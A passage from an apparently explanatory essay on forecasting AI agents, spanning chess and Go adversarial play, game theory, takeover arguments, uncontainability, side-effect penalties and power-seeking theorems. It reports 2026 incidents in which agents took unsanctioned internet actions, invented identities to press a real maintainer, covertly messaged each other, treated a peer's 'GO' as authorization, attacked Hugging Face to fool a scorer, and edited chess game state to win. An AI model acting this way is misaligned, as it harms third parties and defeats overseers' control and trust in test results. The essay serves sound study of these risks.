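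Online results may also overstate Leela's strength because of who plays and how. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs games by handicap and rating, suggests that people who keep winning stop or switch to a harder level, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Players also tend to copy Leela's fast pace. A commenter adds that people may resign early when nothing is at stake and a rematch is always available.

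Another commenter, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in his life, beat Leela on about his tenth try when it was missing both bishops and both knights. He traded more pieces until Leela had only a few possible moves each turn, then checked that he was safe against every one. With so few moves to search, Leela's superhuman search gave it much less of an advantage. Kaufman's next challenge, with two knights missing, may show a milder version of this effect. In test games beforehand, one blitz specialist beat Leela convincingly, which he hadn't managed at queen for knight, a handicap Kaufman considers similar in size.

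### A superhuman record and a strange opponent

Leela's specialized networks exploit weaknesses that people share. Go players have also exploited weaknesses in a superhuman program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

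In Go, players take turns placing stones and can capture a group by surrounding it. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

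The attacking program is bad at ordinary Go. Human amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs who don't know the trick. Elo ratings can't represent this circle because they describe each player with a single number. A score of 97% would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, and the amateurs would have to be rated higher still.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The researchers tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and trained a program with a different kind of neural network. Each defence helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won about 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three defended programs, mostly with variations on the same ring.

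KataGo's record is still an excellent guide to games against people who simply try to play good Go. Unlike those opponents, the attackers had an enormous number of practice games against a target that didn't change. This difference matters for agents that deal with the public. In the invented car sale, 200 sales to ordinary buyers are good evidence about the next ordinary buyer, but weak evidence about one who has bought access to the same agent, practised on it for a week, and found a message that makes it accept $5,000.

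### When both sides can gain

A car sale isn't a zero-sum game, because a deal can leave both the buyer and the seller better off. The theorems are much weaker for games like this. Game theorists describe such games by their equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no player could do better by changing only their own. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the same value, but in other games different equilibria can give very different results.

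Suppose the seller won't accept less than $8,000 and a buyer won't pay more than $9,000. Each writes down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the sale goes through at the midpoint. If both write $8,100, neither can gain by changing their number alone, because asking for more or offering less would lose the deal. The same is true if both write $8,900, or any other price between $8,000 and $9,000. If the seller asks for $9,500 and the buyer offers $7,500, there is no sale, but this is also an equilibrium.

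So we can't predict the price, or even whether there will be a deal, just from knowing that both sides are perfectly rational. A forecaster can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a suitable outcome class. Every equilibrium with a sale meets the $8,000 target, so the owner only needs to know how likely the talks are to break down, not the exact price.

Repeated dealings allow even more outcomes. Suppose two car dealers swap cars every week, and each can either describe their car honestly or hide its faults. If both are honest, each gains 3. If both hide faults, each gains 1. If only one hides them, that dealer gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In a single swap, each dealer does better by hiding faults, whatever the other does.

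Now suppose that after each swap there is a probability δ that they will meet again, and that each dealer stays honest until the other cheats and then hides faults forever. Honesty is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating now is worth 5, plus 1 for every later swap, which adds δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. If they are likely enough to meet again, permanent honesty is an equilibrium. Permanent cheating is still one too.

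Folk theorems generalize this. As δ approaches 1, nearly every average result that the dealers could jointly produce becomes an equilibrium, provided that it gives each of them a payoff of more than 1, which is what a dealer can secure no matter what the other does. So minimax still gives us a floor for each player, but theory alone predicts very little above it. To predict more, we need to know the dealers' habits, what they expect of each other, and what customs they share.

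Finding an equilibrium can also be hard. A computer can efficiently find one for a two-player zero-sum game written out as a table, though the table for chess would be impossibly large. For games in general, *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) gave strong evidence that no efficient method exists. If the players can't work out an equilibrium, we have less reason to expect them to be in one. Whether agents that learn as they play will move towards one is a separate question.

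Skill still matters in these games. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and break them. It scored more than twice the human average, according to its developers' 2022 paper in *Science*. We can reasonably expect a better negotiator to do better on average, but we lose the guarantee, because the other players can always unite against whoever is ahead.

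### From chess to conflict with a superior AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, and that we can know this without knowing how, just as we can be sure of losing to Stockfish without predicting its moves. They think the real world favours the smarter side even more than chess does, because we know all the rules of chess but not everything that physics, biology and human psychology allow. An Aztec who saw Spanish ships arrive, for example, could not have worked out what a gun would do.

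The odds games support part of this argument. Strong players used to think a master with an extra rook would obviously beat any program in a slow game, and they were wrong. Speed may matter as well. Leela has to wait while its opponent thinks, but a commenter on titotal's essay points out that an AI in a real conflict would not. If extra thinking time is worth hundreds of rating points to human players, an opponent that can force us to play at its pace has a large advantage that chess ratings don't measure.

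The AI safety communicator Robert Miles argued that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". Titotal's main objection is that the same reasoning would show that Stockfish must beat an amateur who has an extra queen, and it doesn't. The specialized networks can overcome much larger handicaps, but Xiong's win suggests that there is still a limit. Early in a conflict, humanity's advantage could be far larger than an extra queen. We would have the world's armies, while the AI would depend on us for electricity and hardware. People could also use weaker AIs that they control.

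Several of titotal's readers replied that a clever AI wouldn't start a fight it expected to lose. It would cooperate, hide its intentions and build up resources until it was ahead. This is a good reply if the AI can hide successfully, but hiding is itself a contest, and the AI doesn't have every advantage in it. Titotal needed about 50 games to beat Stockfish with an extra rook, and Xiong needed more than a day. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, quoted in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, notes that people testing an AI's safeguards can fail, learn and try again, while an AI that is caught once may be much worse off. But people can't try again after an AI has openly won.

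Other objections concern the analogy itself. The rules of chess give the players opposite aims, but people and AIs might both gain from a deal, and then there may be no single value to forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that a superintelligence's aims would conflict with ours, but the chess comparison doesn't support that claim. Humanity also isn't one player. That could help us, since an AI would have to defeat many groups, or hurt us, since it could bargain with each group separately.

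We also don't know how much skill matters in such a conflict. In matching pennies, a superintelligence can't expect to win more than half the time against a player who flips a coin, while in Go there was far more to discover than human experts had thought. Real conflicts depend partly on luck, which makes the result of a single conflict harder to predict than the result of a long match. But advances in weapons and medicine over the last few centuries suggest that people are far from the limit of what planning and research can achieve, so it would be rash to assume the real world is much like matching pennies.

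Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that no AI has a record of conflicts with humanity. We trust Stockfish to win because it has played an enormous number of games under the same rules, and even a record like that can mislead when the opponent does something new, as KataGo's did. We don't know our own weaknesses either, and an AI could study us to find them, much as the Go researchers studied KataGo.

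The argument therefore works best as a conditional forecast. If an AI were far better than people at everything that matters in a conflict, had an aim that required defeating us, and had time to reduce our lead in resources, we should expect it to win, even if nobody could describe how. The comparison with chess doesn't show how likely those conditions are. It also assumes that the opponent acts only within the game, which an agent with open channels may not do.

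## Mapping what open channels let an agent reach

Chess ratings predict who will win as long as both players stick to chess. A player who cares only about the result, and who can also talk to the opponent, the referee and the bank, has other ways to win. A forecast of the result may still hold, and the extra options may even make a win more likely, but a forecast of how the player will win, and at whose expense, is no longer reliable. Similarly, a passenger going to the airport assumes the driver will keep to the roads, but a driver who would do anything to arrive on time might get there just as reliably by driving through someone's garden.

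### From a paper grid to the internet

Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, and a computer can quickly list them all. Chess has far too many to list, but the rules of the abstract game still exclude many outcomes. No sequence of legal moves can give White a second king or change anything outside the game.

Someone playing chess across a table could also choose a move that this particular opponent tends to misread, hum until the opponent loses concentration, offer the opponent money to lose, bribe the referee, or swap two pieces while nobody is looking. The rules forbid most of this but don't make it impossible, whereas they do make it impossible to have a second king. A chess program with internet access could pay somebody else to do any of it.

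A domain is rich, relative to our own intelligence, if it has too many strategies, too irregularly arranged, for us to search for all the best ones, and if what we know about how it works doesn't let us easily rule out particular events. Abstract chess meets only the first condition, but noughts and crosses between real players can meet both. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives a far-fetched example in which a program finds a way onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent. By this standard, a real game of noughts and crosses is a richer domain than abstract Go, although Go is vastly more complicated.

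*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he has clear input and output channels. Emmy is part of the world she acts on and has no such clear boundary. Every AI program is in Emmy's position to some extent, because it runs on a physical machine. In an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002, an evolutionary algorithm searched for a circuit that would produce a regular signal. One of its circuits was a radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. The researchers had chosen the components but hadn't thought of the rest of the laboratory as an input.

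### Strategies we can't foresee

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if we can't work out in advance what strategies it might use. The classic reason is that it is smarter than us, which is Vinge's principle again. But as Arbital points out, a less capable agent can also surprise people by searching among options that people find hard to handle. The evolutionary algorithm that found the radio did this without any intelligence.

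Strong uncontainability goes further. An agent has this property if it can use facts we don't know, so that we wouldn't expect its plan to work even if we saw the plan. Suppose we asked somebody from the 10th century how people in the 20th would cool their houses. They might suggest building somewhere cooler, or diverting a stream through the living room. They wouldn't suggest an air conditioner, and they wouldn't expect one to work even if we showed them a complete blueprint, because they don't know that a gas cools as it expands, or that electricity can drive a compressor.

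History is the main reason to think a much more capable agent would have options like this. People in the 10th century had much the same brains as we do, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know every law of nature that matters. Human psychology is an especially likely source of surprises, because we understand it poorly and people have often been slow to see a new kind of manipulation coming.

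However, we know some domains very well. Chemistry gives us good reason to believe that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The apparent absence of visitors from other civilisations is weaker evidence that no agent will travel faster than light, since their absence would be harder to explain if undiscovered physics allowed it.

The air conditioner is also a slightly misleading guide to what one agent might do, because it took a very large number of people centuries of work. An agent with a browser and two weeks to work seems more likely to surprise its owner with facts that somebody already knows than with new discoveries.

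Some alignment theorists claim that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be for all we know, because most things affect so many others. Because "almost all" is vague, they restate the claim as a probability, saying we should give every superintelligence "at least a 1/3 probability of being cognitively uncontainable" unless its options are extremely restricted. Their example of an exception is a system that can only report whether a mathematical statement follows from the standard axioms of set theory.

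The 1/3 is a subjective estimate, and it concerns superintelligences rather than today's agents. It is most useful as a limit on confidence. Anyone who accepts it can be at most two-thirds sure of having foreseen what such a system might do.

### Combining the channels

For today's agents, the practical difficulty is usually the number of possible action sequences. If an agent has 5 options at each of 10 steps, it can follow 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, different sequences. With 50 options at each step, there are about 10¹⁷. A computer that checked a million sequences per second would need about 10 seconds for the first case and about 3,100 years for the second.

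Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that an agent determines its path only as it works, revising its plan after each result.

A forecaster can make a much shorter list by ignoring the order of the steps and asking what the agent can get access to. The forecaster lists every channel the agent starts with and what each one gives access to, then adds anything the agent could get by combining entries, repeating this last step until nothing new turns up. With 20 entries, there are only 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to check.

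For the invented car-selling agent, which starts with a browser, an email account and a payments account, part of the list might look like this:

| What the agent has | What it can get |
|---|---|
| Browser and email | Accounts on sales sites |
| Payments and an account on a sales site | Paid advertising |
| Payments and email | A person who will work for an afternoon |
| A person who will work for an afternoon | Somebody to show the car, make calls or visit an office |

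The agent can't show anyone a car through the email or payments account, but it can use the two together to hire someone who can. It could also pay this person to pose as a rival buyer and push up the price. The owner's forecast of a sale might be correct in both cases, but in the second the real buyer would be tricked into paying more.

An agent can also work backwards from something it wants. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 did this during a security exercise. To reach its target, the model wanted to publish harmful software in a public registry. That required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The model couldn't find a free number or get the money for one, so it went back a step and found a free email provider it could use. Fifteen real systems then ran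 the software, including one at a security company that the model didn't know existed.

When an agent lacks something, we also need to ask whether a substitute would work. A forecaster who ruled out the registry because the agent had no phone or money would have stopped too soon.

This method can miss combinations that don't occur to us, and even the first entries in the list may be wrong. For example, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner realized that it did. Testing the channels is therefore better than copying them from a description of the set-up. The list also needs a date because developers may update the model, change its instructions or give it more tools, as Lou and colleagues note.

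### Networks, tools and institutions

On a network, we need to know who else is connected as well as what the agent can contact. Even a request to read a web page sends data to whoever runs the site, and any service that two agents share can carry messages between them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how many of the company's agents in training had no internet access or approved way to communicate, but could install software from a shared internal service. The agents began leaving notes for each other there and turned it into a message board.

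Software tools differ widely in how much they add to what an agent can do. A button that changes the price on an advert has only a few possible effects, while a browser, or a tool that runs any code the agent writes, lets the agent do whatever the machine and its permissions allow.

In an exercise from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent had to make a post on a locally hosted social media site show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings and discovered that its browser had full administrative rights over the machine. It used those rights to change the time and then received its reward. It makes sense to list a tool by its permissions rather than its purpose, because somebody who had listed this browser as "for posting" would have missed what the agent could do with it.

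Institutions extend an agent's reach by giving its words consequences. An account may come with credit and a good reputation, and a contract can oblige people to act long after the agent has finished. An agent with delegated authority can commit its owner, sometimes to more than the owner intended. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about a refund. In the invented car sale, an agent that emails "It's yours for $8,000" may have sold the car, even if the owner thinks of email as a way to answer questions.

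A computer system usually gives the same authority to anyone who has the right login details. If somebody has left a password in a public file, an agent that can read the file may be able to reach everything the password unlocks. The list of what an agent can reach should therefore include access it might find as well as access its owner gave it.

### Winning at chess without playing better

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested what language models do when they play chess through an open channel. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), its researchers told models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them a general-purpose command line to do it with. Some reasoning models altered the stored position instead of trying to outplay the engine. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that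 normal play wouldn't work.

Someone with a list of the channels could have seen before the first game that a model might tamper with it, because the models had no real chance of winning by playing chess, could edit the game's files, and had been told to win. Chess ratings would have been enough to predict that the models would be outclassed, but not that the game might end with a recorded win for them. Only the experiment could show which models would tamper unprompted. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would do it.

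### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks that AI agents had to break into to solve a security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

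In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

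AISI admits it didn't expect agents to use their internet access to act against real people. But that access allowed this from the start, since anyone with open internet access can create accounts on public sites and write to strangers. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

A forecaster could also have expected trouble because the task was difficult. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had no solution within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. That behavior and the plan with the invented identities would have been much harder to predict. It still isn't clear when, or how far, the agents understood that the people were real.

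### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier that month, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string of text called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers got into part of the company's production systems.

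METR's investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents on the message board had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check *how* they had got them. Fortune (2026) had given a different explanation at the end of July, reporting that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test.

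OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags and passed, and OpenAI reports that their extra work did not improve their scores. OpenAI still describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident. Both explanations could be right about different agents or different stages of the attack.

A forecaster who knew for certain that these agents wanted to pass the test, and assumed the agents were well informed, would have predicted that they would submit their flags and stop. Dennett's method requires us to work out what an agent believes as well as what it wants, and this prediction would have been wrong because the agents had a false belief about the scorer.

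METR's account has limits too. The investigators relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The AI readers made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for some time. The data was also missing a small part of the activity of the agents being investigated.

OpenAI had a good deal of evidence before it started these runs on 7 July. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, and some had got onto the internet and used publicly exposed Hugging Face login details. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced suspicious network activity on 27 June to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes how the company failed to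 act on several such signs.

The test results contained another clue. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

With all these records, a forecaster on 7 July could reasonably have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would look for a way onto the internet and try to contact each other, and that Hugging Face was one place they might go. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds would join a coordinated attack. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, titled her post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

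How the agents would affect each other was probably the hardest part to foresee. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its instructions didn't cover an attack on an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first agent treated this as authorization. Neither agent had any authority over Hugging Face's systems. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to join.

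OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. "Unexpected" seems fair for the combination, but less so for its parts, since the company's records already contained evidence of each. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that it should have responded faster to some early signs. But those signs look clearer now than they did then, because we know which ones mattered. To judge how good a warning they gave, we would need to know how many similar alerts were not followed by an incident.

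None of these cases is evidence of *strong* uncontainability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used some previously unreported software flaws, but security engineers could understand the flaws once they had found them, and explaining what had happened required no new law of nature.

### Counting the uneventful runs

To estimate how often such incidents happen, we need to count the runs without one as well as the incidents themselves. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own security-test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs.

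| Tests | Runs or agents | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| OpenAI, as reported by METR | Tens of thousands | About 700 | At most about 4% |

AISI's share is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two shares aren't a fair comparison of how dangerous the agents were. AISI counted unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real system. AISI also deliberately gave its agents internet access. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from a single exercise, in which the made-up target company happened to share its name with a real website.

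The average also combines models with very different rates. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. If those 44 runs were independent and equally risky, seeing no incidents would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6.6%.

But the runs weren't all independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. The dependence was much stronger at OpenAI. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% joined the attack. For a forecaster, the 700 attackers are therefore closer to one large event than to 700 separate ones. Knowing whether an agent had found the message board was far more useful for predicting whether it would attack than knowing the overall share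 of agents that did.

The setting can matter just as much. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) announced a deeper analysis of both its own incidents and AISI's, which may provide better figures for the other cases.

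Suppose the owner in the invented car business checks all 200 past jobs and finds none in which the agent contacted or paid anybody it shouldn't have. If the jobs were independent and alike, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, because an agent with that rate would complete 200 jobs without an incident about one time in 20. If the agent has had its payments account for only the last 15 jobs, only those 15 are evidence of how it handles money, and its rate of improper payments could be as high as 18%.

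## Forecasting side effects

A side effect is a change that an agent causes but that isn't part of its aim. An agent can achieve exactly what its owner forecast and still make other things worse. Nobody can list every possible side effect, but we can predict some from what the aim leaves out, and others from the means that agents with very different aims find useful.

### What the aim leaves out

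Suppose someone cares about three goods and has 12 units of a resource to share among them. Each good is worth the square root of the amount it gets, so each extra unit adds less value than the last. The person tells an agent to maximize the combined value of goods 1 and 2, and forgets to mention good 3. The agent starts with 2 units in good 1, 2 in good 2 and 8 in good 3, then gradually moves units out of good 3, splitting them equally between the other two.

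| Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Value the agent measures | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5.56 | 5.56 | 0.89 | 4.71 | 5.66 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The measured value rises throughout. The true value rises at first, because good 3 started above its best share, and then falls. It drops below its starting level only when less than 0.9 units of good 3 remain, so for most of this time, anyone checking on the agent would have found the person better off than at the start.

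In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who wants more of every attribute on some list, where the attributes compete for limited resources. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. They prove that if the agent optimizes this objective fully and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could give up a little of an omitted attribute, put the freed resources into an included one, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

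The lowest level isn't always a disaster. In the example the person ends up with 4.90 instead of 5.66, because no good can fall below zero. A second theorem covers unlimited losses, and it has two conditions:

- For any level of true value, the possible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
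- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The true value then eventually drops below any given level, however the agent optimizes. Compactness is also necessary, because without it Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete objective that an agent could pursue to the limit without this loss. One set of conditions that guarantees compactness mainly requires diminishing returns, meaning that the extra value from moving a unit of resources into any attribute must shrink towards zero.

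The theorems suggest that a forecaster should ask, for each thing the objective omits, whether the agent could score higher by giving it up. It may not be able to. For example, a clean car sells for more than a dirty one, so an agent selling a car has a reason to get it washed even if nobody mentioned cleanliness. Side effects also depend on how far the agent optimizes. If the person in the example had asked for a measured value of 4.00 and no more, the agent could have stopped at the best possible allocation.

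Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to require the agent to leave every omitted attribute as it was, so that any gain it measures is a real gain. But with good 3 fixed at 8 units, the agent in the example can't improve anything, because the other 4 units are already evenly split. The second is to keep revising the objective to include whatever currently matters most at the margin. At the start, a small extra amount of good 1 or good 2 is worth twice as much as the same amount of good 3, so the agent's early work helps. Once there are 4 units of each good, extra amounts of all three are worth the same, and someone has to revise the objective. This second remedy works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react.

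### Means that serve almost any aim

Money, continued operation and open options are useful for many purposes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this to argue that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence. If he is right, we can predict some of an agent's intermediate goals even when we don't know its final aim.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. For example, an agent may have to choose between going left, which shuts it down for good, and going right, which lets it settle permanently in either of two other states. The three final states are worth 5, 3 and 1 to the agent, but we don't know which is worth which. Shutdown is worth 5 in only two of the six possible assignments, so going right is best in the other four.

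The team measures the power of a state *s* by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives each step relative to the one before. The formula leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't affect. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

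The main theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. For any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Agents therefore tend not to end up in any particular final state, including shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

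These results assume an agent that acts perfectly, sees the whole state of a finite world, and cares only about its long-run average reward. Some of the other theorems cover less patient agents but require more symmetry in the world. "Most" also gives every reassignment equal weight, although designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to generalize, but they only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

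The same mathematics predicts that an agent will avoid some side effects. A robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase if breaking it would reduce what the robot could do later. This prediction depends only on the robot's own options, so if breaking the vase takes away somebody else's options and none of the robot's, the theorem gives no reason to expect the robot to be careful.

### What changes when the agent is trained

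Real agents don't act perfectly, and their aims come from training rather than a random draw. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally and extends the results to decision procedures that we could redirect towards other outcomes by changing their parameters.

Aims are harder to deal with. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider every goal that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training, such as "reach the coin" and "reach the end" in CoinRun. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can accept shutdown or carry on. If it carries on, there are *n* states it could keep returning to. For any goal that makes shutdown the best choice, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states. The new goal fits the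 training equally well but favours carrying on. Each such goal has *n* possible swaps, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, or at least 90% if there are nine such states.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem depends on several assumptions, most of which they state. It assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to anything it encountered in training. Shutdown must also be new to the agent, so the theorem doesn't cover agents whose training included shutdown. The most doubtful assumption is that training picks at random among the goals consistent with it, since training may well favour simple goals or the intended one.

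Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks the leading arguments fail to establish the third claim.

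Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a task. In some of the 2026 incidents, agents took access nobody had given them because it seemed useful for passing a test. Those agents pursued more than Thorstad's example would suggest, though nothing close to power over humanity.

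Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires as they are. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict behaviour if agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. For an ordinary job, then, a forecaster should look for specific opportunities. If a second account, a larger budget or a spare buyer would make success more certain, and the agent can easily get one, the forecaster can reasonably predict that it will try.

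### Compared with what?

Instead of predicting side effects one by one, researchers have tried to measure them in general and train agents to keep the total low. The agent gets its normal reward minus a penalty:

*r*(*s*, *a*) − β × *d*(new state; baseline state)

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban because, with a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it but still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

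In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show how much the effect of a side-effect penalty depends on its baseline. They tested agents in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline encourages the agent to keep the world as it was, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it. On a scale from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, and agents with the more sophisticated penalties scored 0.

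We can avoid this *interference* by comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. But this inaction baseline causes another problem in a gridworld where a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call *offsetting*. Most versions of the penalty with this baseline scored 0, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty.

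A stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped it. It penalizes each change only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue, and in these tests the baseline avoided both problems. However, putting a vase on a belt does no damage until later, so the comparison also has to include predicted later effects. The baseline also fails to penalize some harm when inaction is dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee in it spills, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee.

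A forecaster faces the same choice when deciding what to blame on an agent. Suppose a car loses $100 in value over the two weeks an agent spends trying to sell it. The car would have lost that value anyway, but a forecaster who compares the outcome with the starting state would count the loss as damage done by the agent.

### How large is the change?

The simplest way to measure a deviation is to ask whether the agent could get the world back to the baseline. This treats all irreversible changes alike, so once the agent has broken one vase, it may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability instead counts how many possible states have become harder to reach:

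*d* = (1/*N*) × sum over all states *x* of max(*R*(baseline; *x*) − *R*(current; *x*), 0)

*N* is the number of states, and *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent in a puzzle where it has to push a box out of its way. With the simple measure, the agent always pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer path and pushed the box to a place where it could still be recovered.

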